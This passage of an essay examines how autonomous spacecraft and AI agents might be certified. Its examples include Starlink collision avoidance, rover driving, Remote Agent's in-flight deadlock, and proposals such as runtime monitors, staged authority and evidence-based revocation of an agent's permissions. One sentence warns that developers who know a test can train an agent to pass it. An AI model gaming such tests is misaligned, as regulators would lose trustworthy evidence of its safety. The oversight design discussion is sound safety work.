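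People set the box, the limit and the procedure, but nobody approves the individual manoeuvres. According to its report to the FCC, SpaceX (2026) moves a satellite when the chance of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, a much stricter limit than the industry norm of 1 in 10,000. Its satellites made 207,152 such manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, or about 1,140 a day. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) gives 148,696 for the previous six months. These totals are an imperfect measure of crowding because SpaceX changes its threshold. *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* (De Selding) makes this point about an earlier rise.

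No authority certified this software. SpaceX reports on it twice a year under voluntary commitments that the FCC recorded in its orders. The latest report lists 22 encounters in which a satellite did not reduce the risk as intended. SpaceX attributes 19 of them to predictions of the other object's path that were too inconsistent, inaccurate or late, and the other three to an outage of the website that distributes warnings. Although these causes lay outside its satellites, an aviation authority would still count all 22 as failures of the function, because the hazard is the same regardless of whose data were wrong.

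Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics, told Pultarova that each manoeuvre leaves about a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, and that Starlink could pass a million manoeuvres by June 2027. If his figure is right, the chance of at least one collision over a million manoeuvres is about 63% (1 − 1/e). His figure may be too pessimistic, because the software is supposed to keep changing a plan until the risk falls below 3 in 10 million. If every manoeuvre left exactly that risk, the chance would be 26%. Both results assume accurate predictions, but Tommaso Sgobba, who directs an international space safety association, told Pultarova that changes in air drag make the predictions highly inaccurate.

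SpaceX's satellites still have a far better operating record than any AI agent. The journalist Jonathan O'Callaghan credits the company with proving that thousands of satellites can fly without collisions. Ten thousand satellites accumulate about 88 million hours in a year. By the 3/T rule, a year without a collision would show, with 95% confidence, a collision rate below one per 29 million satellite-hours. That would meet aviation's limit for a hazardous failure, but the limit for a catastrophic failure is 34 times stricter. SpaceX could collect this evidence because its satellites carry no people who could die in a failure.

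SpaceX also argues that human approval can be too slow. Its paper *Stargaze* describes an encounter in late 2025 in which another operator's satellite manoeuvred five hours before it was due to pass a Starlink satellite, cutting the expected distance between them from about 9,000 metres to 60. SpaceX's sensors detected the change, and the Starlink satellite planned its own manoeuvre within an hour. SpaceX says that requiring human approval might have led to failure. Five hours seems long enough for a person to approve one manoeuvre, so this example is weaker than SpaceX suggests. The number of manoeuvres is a better argument, because staff who had to approve 1,140 a day would have little time to examine each one.

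### Two systems acting at once

Automatic avoidance becomes dangerous when both satellites manoeuvre without coordinating. Suppose satellite A will pass 100 metres above satellite B. A's software lowers A's path by 400 metres, so that A will pass 300 metres below B. B's software, which has no data on A's manoeuvre, also lowers B's path by 400 metres. Both satellites have used fuel, and they will again pass 100 metres apart. Airliners avoid this problem because their collision-avoidance systems use radio to coordinate which aircraft climbs and which descends.

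Satellite operators have mostly relied on people to avoid collisions. When an early Starlink satellite had a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting Europe's Aeolus satellite in 2019, the European Space Agency contacted SpaceX and then moved Aeolus, while the Starlink satellite stayed put. Under a later standing agreement between NASA and SpaceX, SpaceX makes all the avoidance manoeuvres, and NASA announces its own manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and doesn't change them.

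Hejduk and colleagues note that this fails when both fleets replan at short notice, because neither operator can learn the other's plan in time. Even if one has promised to do the avoiding, the other may be making a routine adjustment. They call the situation "simply not resolvable" under existing arrangements and propose a central service that screens both operators' plans within minutes and records who will move.

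NASA tested autonomous collision avoidance with Starling, a swarm of four small satellites near one of Starlink's orbits. Hejduk and colleagues planned the experiment so that harmless encounters would trigger the system, people would watch and could stop it, and operators would handle any serious encounter by hand. NASA reports that Starling used SpaceX's screening service to accept responsibility for manoeuvring, and one of its satellites then planned and flew a manoeuvre away from a Starlink satellite. Autonomy was therefore accepted in stages, much as in a flight-test programme. SpaceX opened the service to other operators on 25 August 2026, according to SatNews (2026).

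A shared service helps only those who use it, and SpaceX reports that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither their planned paths nor their contact details. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), China told the United Nations that its space station had to dodge Starlink satellites twice in 2021, but the United States disputed that the satellites had come close enough to be a danger. American companies also disagree with each other. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX, Amazon Clash on Satellite Collision Risks* reports that SpaceX blamed Amazon for forcing 30 manoeuvres within hours of one launch, while Amazon blamed SpaceX for lowering its own satellites' orbits.

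### Driving on Mars

Drivers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) send a Mars rover a series of waypoints, and the rover chooses its own path between them across ground that nobody has mapped in detail. It photographs the ground ahead, builds a height map, compares possible paths and takes the best one. JPL engineers found that this software had assessed the ground for 88% of the 17.7 kilometres that the Perseverance rover drove in its first Martian year. People had checked the rest of the route beforehand. NASA's rovers can also pick rocks for their laser instruments to analyse, by searching camera images for features that scientists have specified.

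The rover's drivers limit its choices by setting waypoints, marking areas to avoid and capping how far it may tilt. If the software finds no acceptable path, the rover stops and waits for instructions. An aircraft cannot stop where it is, which is the main reason this autonomy is easier to accept on Mars. NASA also owns the rover, so it can accept the risk of a bad drive itself.

Stopping isn't always safe, however. In 2009 the Spirit rover became stuck in soft soil, and NASA eventually gave up trying to free it. R&D World cites that loss as one reason for JPL's caution about routes. A height map shows slopes and boulders well but not whether the ground will bear the rover's weight.

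### Remote Agent

In May 1999, NASA gave a program called Remote Agent control of Deep Space 1, a probe built to test new technology. The probe was about 96 million kilometres from Earth, so a command took more than five minutes to arrive. Controllers sent goals, which one part of the program turned into a timed plan. Another part issued commands to carry out the plan, and a third diagnosed faults and proposed ways to recover. Remote Agent is the closest precedent in space for an AI agent, although engineers wrote its knowledge of the spacecraft by hand.

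NASA accepted Remote Agent as an experiment. It had control for a limited period, and controllers could halt it by radio. It started at 11 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May, ran well for almost a day and handled a simulated instrument failure. According to SpaceDaily, the team noticed at 7 a.m. on Tuesday that the program had not shut down the ion engine when it should have. The part of the program that issued commands had stopped, while other parts continued. The spacecraft was healthy, so controllers collected data before halting the experiment that afternoon.

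The cause was a deadlock, in which two parts of a program each wait for the other. Suppose part A checks for a message from part B, finds none and goes to sleep until a signal wakes it. The fault occurs only if B sends the message and the signal in the brief gap after A has checked but before A is asleep. The signal then has no effect, so A sleeps indefinitely, and if B is waiting for a reply, it stops too.

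Nicola Muscettola, a member of the team, told John McHale that they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without encountering the bug. By the 3/T rule, 3,000 clean runs are consistent with a bug that appears once in 1,000 runs. But if the bug had been that rare in flight, it would have been very unlikely to appear on the first run there. The ground runs probably did not reproduce the timing of events on the spacecraft, so more of them might not have exposed the bug.

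Engineers had also examined the program with a model checker, a tool that explores every possible order of events in a simplified model of the software. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that it found five timing errors early on, and that the developers acknowledged testing would not have found them. The deadlock in flight had the same form as one of the five, but it was in a neighbouring part of the program that the check had not covered, and nobody had looked for the same mistake there. After the flight, a second team quickly found the deadlock with the same method.

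Muscettola's team understood the bug well enough to continue without repairing it, whereas an aircraft authority would have wanted the repair first. On Friday 21 May, Remote Agent made a new plan and flew the probe for six more hours. NASA officials said the two sessions met every objective.

An agent built on a language model would also run inside software whose parts exchange messages, so it could have this fault too. Engineers could use model checking to look for the fault, but it would help much less in judging whether the agent's plans were wise.

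NASA has continued to fly automated planners. Its *What is Starling?* describes the Starling swarm as the first use of fully distributed automated planning aboard several spacecraft, meaning the satellites shared the planning among themselves.

### Routes written by a language model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove two routes, roughly 400 metres in all, that Anthropic's language model Claude had planned on Earth. Claude received orbital images and ground-slope data. It identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints, according to Tech Briefs. It wrote the path in Rover Markup Language, which human drivers also use.

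JPL's engineers checked the plans before sending them. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, they made only minor changes, for example where ground-level photographs, which Claude had not received, showed sand ripples more clearly. They also ran the commands through JPL's "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the readings a real rover would send back. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* adds that Claude used the same images and data as human planners. During the drives, the rover's navigation software still chose the detailed path between waypoints.

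Claude therefore had wide freedom to propose a route but no authority to carry it out, like the agent that drafts a diversion plan for a dispatcher. The two drives show that engineers can turn a language model's output into a fixed list of commands and check the whole list before the rover moves, but they are too few to show how often the model would propose a bad route. The simulation mainly confirmed that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. It could also predict a dangerous tilt if the terrain data were right, but it could not account for soft ground missing from the data.

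Language models have also run aboard spacecraft. In 2025 the crew of China's Tiangong station began using an assistant called Wukong, and a version of Meta's Llama model ran on the International Space Station. Both were meant to help astronauts find information. SatNews reported in August 2026 that Shield AI and Sedaro had validated an "AI pilot" aboard a satellite, but an "AI pilot" is not necessarily a language model.

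A language model that planned drives aboard the rover could avoid the wait for a new plan from Earth, but the drivers would no longer see the route before the rover drives it. JPL would also have to put a simulation aboard and decide beforehand which results should make the rover stop and wait.

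## What other routes to approval have been proposed?

Space agencies have mostly accepted autonomous decisions one mission at a time. A company that wants to sell aircraft with an AI agent aboard needs an approval that covers thousands of flights, and it cannot get one by the usual methods. Researchers and officials have suggested approving a written argument instead of a process, licensing the agent like a pilot, widening its authority in stages, and updating the approval as the agent and its surroundings change.

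### Approving an argument

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Unlike DO-178C's list of objectives, it must include an explanation of why the evidence suits the particular system. According to a 2015 report from the research institute SRI, assurance cases can in principle fit a system more closely than guidelines do and adapt faster to new techniques. Driverless road vehicles already have a similar standard, UL 4600, and *Holistic Assurance Case for System-of-Systems* adapts its approach to aircraft.

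In December 2015, the FAA brought engineers together to reduce the existing standards to a few properties that any approvable product must have. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains the three they settled on:

- intent: the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, measured against what the people concerned want
- correctness: the product does what the description says, in all foreseeable conditions
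- innocuity: any part of the product that the description does not call for has no unacceptable effect

An authority could approve a product that has all three Overarching Properties. Holloway calls their sufficiency an assumption, since nobody has conclusively shown it. The working group spent most of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for judging whether a product has the properties, but case studies in a European project revealed deficiencies in the criteria. The group then turned to written arguments. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) explains how to build and assess them. The FAA and the aircraft company Joby Aviation paid for part of that work. According to Paul and colleagues, the FAA and NASA are considering the properties as a basis for approving software that existing standards cannot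 assure.

Suppose a company puts an agent on an uncrewed cargo aircraft that is flown by conventional software. Throughout the flight, the agent names the airport it would divert to, as pilots do, and it may order the diversion if a fault or bad weather makes the destination doubtful. It can do nothing else. A separate monitor rejects any airport that is closed, out of range or below the weather limits, or whose runway is too short. If the monitor rejects the agent's choice, the aircraft uses an alternate that dispatchers picked before departure. A short case for approval would look like this.

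| Property | Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written criteria fully describe a good diversion | Review by captains and dispatchers; comparison with past diversions | Somebody left out a criterion |
| Correctness | The aircraft diverts only to airports that meet the criteria | DO-178C evidence for the monitor; simulated emergencies | Weather reports or runway notices are wrong |
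| Innocuity | Nothing else the agent does can cause harm | The agent has one kind of output; a limit on how often it may divert | Needless diversions |

Innocuity would be the hardest claim to support for an agent with 20 tools. Paul and colleagues had trouble with it even for their runway alignment network, because engineers cannot identify the parts of a network that don't trace to a requirement. They instead propose that the applicant identify every way the network could fail and counter each one, either in the network's own requirements or in the equipment that uses its output. They concede that proving such a list complete is hard. The cargo design avoids most of this trouble by giving the agent only one task, and it relies on ordinary software for most of correctness.

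Intent is then the weakest claim, because the agent's choice can pass every check and still be poor. Engineers could add rules for smoke in the hold, cargoes of lithium batteries and airports without a fire crew, but the company wants an agent for situations that nobody listed. Holloway's framework lets applicants assume, without justification, that the people concerned know enough to express what they want. That assumption is safe for a fuel valve, but it is the claim most in doubt for this agent.

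Critics can object that a well-written argument may convince a reviewer of something false. Boeing, for example, had written reasons for rating MCAS failures as "major". Small doubts also add up. If a case depends on ten independent premises and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. Reviewers may also disagree, and there is no checklist to settle it. In *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway accept that applicants will have to negotiate the objectives as well as the work that meets them. They want reviewers to look for "defeaters", meaning gaps and counterarguments, which is much easier when the reasoning is on paper.

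They also cite engineers who applied the method to a small neural network that monitors the health of an aircraft's backup battery. The engineers established innocuity, but could not fully show intent or correctness because of doubts about how well their data represented real conditions. DO-178C's coverage measure, by contrast, did not reveal the problem with the faulty flare network.

### Licensing the agent like a pilot

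People earn a pilot's licence by passing written and practical tests and flying supervised hours, and they keep it by passing regular checks. Examiners could license the diversion agent in a similar way, by testing its knowledge of airspace rules, putting it through simulated emergencies, and having captains supervise its choices for several hundred flights. Its licence could cover one aircraft type in one region, and the authority could suspend it.

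Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026), in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, argue that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists. Degroat (2015), in the earlier *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*, reports that Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan wanted self-driving cars to pass a licensing test, partly because manufacturers use different sensors, maps and software, so the cars' performance will vary as human drivers' does. Researchers have since given language models medical and bar exams. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) notes that tasks involving physical control need a more dynamic test than a written exam.

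However, an exam only samples a candidate's competence, and examiners rely on shared human nature for the rest. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) gives the example of a pilot's strong wish to stay alive. Examiners don't test for this, but they count on it to stop pilots from crashing on purpose. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that organisations can safely delegate to employees partly because employees have careers and reputations to lose, and that software agents do not respond to such incentives in the same way.

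There is some evidence that passing a test is a weaker sign of competence in a machine than in a human pilot. Costello's dissertation, *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, analyses flight tests of an autonomous system doing a naval pilot's job. The system succeeded under controlled conditions but failed in conditions nobody had anticipated, where a pilot would have used judgement.

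Copies of an AI agent can also repeat the same error across a fleet. If one pilot in 500 misreads a certain kind of runway notice, one crew is at risk, but if an agent on 500 aircraft misreads it, all of them may head for the same closed runway on the same evening. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) makes this point about fleets and concludes that software standards currently suit AI better than operator licensing does.

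But the same uniformity allows a far more thorough exam. Examiners can run thousands of copies through different emergencies, replay a bad choice with one fact changed, and repeat everything after an update. They can also test qualities they assume in people, such as whether the agent will refuse a dangerous approach even if that means missing a delivery deadline. This is a good reply, but it turns the exam into a large programme of simulator testing, with the weaknesses of simulators. The licence would then add little beyond a document that an authority can restrict or withdraw.

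Sivak and Schoettle also considered graduated licences, which lift restrictions as a new driver gains experience. According to *Should Autonomous Cars Have to Pass a Driver's Exam?*, they concluded that self-driving cars would not benefit from them as people do. A frozen agent does not learn from practice, so it will make the same mistakes after a year of flying, although there will be more evidence about how it performs.

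### Widening authority in stages

*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) proposes that the US military loosen restrictions on an autonomous system as evidence about it grows. Each licence would cover certain missions in certain conditions. For example, high winds can push a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route off course and make its speed estimates unreliable, which is dangerous near trees and buildings. The authority would first license the drone for light winds over flat ground, then separately for stronger winds or for ground with obstacles, and only later for both together. The Institute for Defense Analyses, where Tate and Grier's team worked, adds that an authority might license only particular combinations of people and machines that have proved dependable together.

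For the diversion agent, the stages might run as follows.

| Stage | The agent's authority | Evidence needed to go further | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | None; engineers compare its choices with the crew's | Captains judge nearly all its choices acceptable | A new version of the agent |
| Advice | Recommends an airport to the crew | Few bad recommendations, and crews catch them | Crews accept bad advice |
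| Cargo over empty land | Diverts without approval | No unsafe diversions; few rejections by the monitor | The monitor misses a bad choice |
| Cargo over towns | The same | Several more years of the same record | Rejections become more frequent |
| Passengers | The same | – | Any of the above |

During the cargo stages, a named official could accept the remaining risk in writing, as in the armed forces.

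The idea has wide support. The Aerospace Industries Association wants regulators to start small and move to more complex applications as they learn from real ones. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2018) compared testing driverless cars to testing new medicines. Reliable Robotics is starting with a cargo aircraft. According to AOPA's *FAA approves Reliable Robotics' path to autonomy certification*, the company announced that the FAA had accepted the basis for certifying its system on the Cessna Caravan.

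Makers of electric air taxis disagree about when to introduce autonomy. Joby plans to begin with pilots and add autonomy later. Aerospace America reported that Wisk was going straight to fully autonomous aircraft, although the FAA had no certification path for them.

The last step is the weak point. If 50 cargo aircraft each fly 100 hours a month for a year without an accident, they accumulate 60,000 hours. By the 3/T rule, that record shows an accident rate no higher than one per 20,000 hours, and the limit for catastrophic failures on a large passenger aeroplane is 50,000 times stricter. No affordable period of cargo flying would be long enough to show that the system meets that limit.

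Defenders of staging can reply that the authority should count events that happen more often than accidents. If the monitor rejects one of the agent's choices every 1,000 hours, the fleet will produce about 60 rejections in a year, which is enough to estimate how often the agent chooses badly. It is too few to establish that the monitor is reliable, because even if the monitor missed no bad choices that year, the authority could conclude only that it misses fewer than about one in 20. Evidence that the monitor is reliable has to come from its design, and staged operation can then check the assumptions about the agent.

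An authority would also have to withdraw permission when the evidence turned bad, which gets harder once a business depends on it. The authority and the business can make this easier by agreeing beforehand on the conditions for withdrawal. The cargo fleet's expected rate is five rejections a month. If the agent has not changed, chance alone would produce twelve or more in a month about once in 15 years, so twelve would be a reasonable signal to return the agent to only giving advice.

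### Keeping an approval valid after a change

The simplest way to handle updates is to freeze the agent, as EASA and the FAA would both do for now. For an agent, that means freezing its instructions and tools as well as its model. Its surroundings can still change, however. If airports adopt a new format for runway notices, the agent may start to misread them even though its software has not changed, so operators would still need the in-service monitoring that EASA expects.

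An authority could also agree to certain changes in advance. The applicant would state what it may change, which tests it will run and what score counts as a pass. For example, it might retrain the diversion agent on the new notices, provided that the new version makes the same choice as the old one in at least 99% of 30,000 simulated emergencies and captains review every difference. Reviewing the maximum of 300 differences at ten minutes each would take 50 hours. The authority would need to supply new emergencies each time, because developers who know the test can train the agent to pass it. It would also have to decide how many objections from captains would block a release.

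The European HUCAN project studied approval as a continuing process for highly automated air traffic systems. *Innovative approaches to approval and certification* (Contissa, Galli and colleagues, 2024) surveys candidate methods, from the EU's AI Act to the US Air Force's approach to testing AI. Lanzi and colleagues conclude that certification must change from a single event into a process that runs from the first design through the system's whole life. In HUCAN's method, a team describes the system and the people who work with it, lists whatever can vary, from normal sensor errors to extreme weather, and builds critical scenarios from the list. The team then assesses the scenarios for safety, liability and other concerns, changes the design, and repeats the cycle as the system matures.

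A group of experts that included EASA staff found the approach sound and useful, but developers in the group found it difficult to apply and asked for operational guidelines. HUCAN's toolbox contains no methods for learning assurance, and Lanzi and colleagues warn against extending methods designed for detection and classification to generative AI and agents trained by reinforcement learning. HUCAN can therefore help a company decide when to collect evidence, but not how much evidence about an agent would be enough.

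A certificate could also record how much authority an agent has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An outside body would issue an "autonomy certificate" to the developer, so that other developers and agents would know how the agent behaves. The diversion agent would need different certificates depending on whether the crew must approve its choice or only watches. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a more capable model would not automatically gain authority. That rule is useful for updates, but the certificate describes how the agent involves people and is weak evidence that its choices are safe.

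Shajari's proposal goes further by tying an agent's authority to the current state of the evidence. A person or organisation first sets a limit on what the agent may do. Software tracks the evidence behind each permission and counts an item only if it is valid and applies to present conditions. Suppose the tests of the diversion agent assumed weather reports less than an hour old. If the data link fails and the reports get older, the test results are still valid but no longer apply, so the agent may recommend a diversion but not order one. It can regain that authority when the link returns, but it can never exceed the original limit.

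The software also numbers each state of authority, so that old permissions cannot be used after the state changes. If the agent orders a diversion under state 41 and the link fails before the autopilot acts, the state becomes 42 and a gate in front of the autopilot rejects the order. Shajari tested this logic on a simulated trading system. The tests show that the mechanism works as programmed there, and Shajari does not present them as evidence about other fields.

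Trading is an easier case than flying because a rejected trade leaves the money where it was, whereas an aircraft keeps burning fuel while nobody is making decisions for it. The evidence is also most likely to stop applying in unusual conditions, which are the ones the company wanted an agent for. The system must therefore always have a safe fallback, such as diverting to the alternate airport that the dispatchers chose. With that fallback, the proposal becomes a form of run-time assurance in which the monitor checks whether the evidence still applies as well as how the aircraft is behaving. The monitor still reacts only to dependencies that somebody has declared. If nobody recorded that the tests assumed fresh weather reports, the agent keeps its full authority even when the reports are out of date.

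### What each route would need

| Route | What an authority could do now | What needs a new standard | What needs new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | Accept one for a single design | How reviewers should judge arguments | Nothing |
| Licence | Require an exam as part of the design approval | What the exam should contain | Letting software take over a pilot's legal duties |
| Stages | Allow shadow operation, advice and some cargo flights | Which results justify the next stage | Passenger flights without a pilot in command |
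| Updates | Approve frozen versions and automatic cuts in authority | Tests for changes agreed in advance; which evidence supports which authority | Possibly, releasing new versions without the authority's approval |

Approval based on a safety argument needs the least change to existing rules. The FAA can record the argument in an issue paper as the agreed means of compliance, and EASA can write a special condition that requires one. Regulators could start with a function that has a credible safety benefit and a modest assurance level, so that reviewers get practice before much depends on their judgement.

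An authority could also use a special condition to require automatic cuts in an agent's permissions, because the aircraft would never do more than its approved design allows. Restoring a permission within the approved limit would be no different from changing autopilot modes, if the authority had reviewed the rules for restoring it. Raising the limit would be a design change.

Licensing would take longest because it conflicts with rules that assign the pilot's duties to a person, and with the FAA's principle of never treating AI as a person. Blanks and colleagues list training, qualifications and licensing among the unresolved issues in increasingly autonomous flight. The UK's Law Commission has begun to examine the underlying law. In its consultation summary, *Aviation Autonomy* (2025), it asks what should happen when the law gives responsibilities to a pilot or remote pilot but a system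 does the work, and how to divide civil and criminal responsibility between people and systems. The consultation covers drones and aircraft that take off vertically, and leaves air traffic management to a second consultation.
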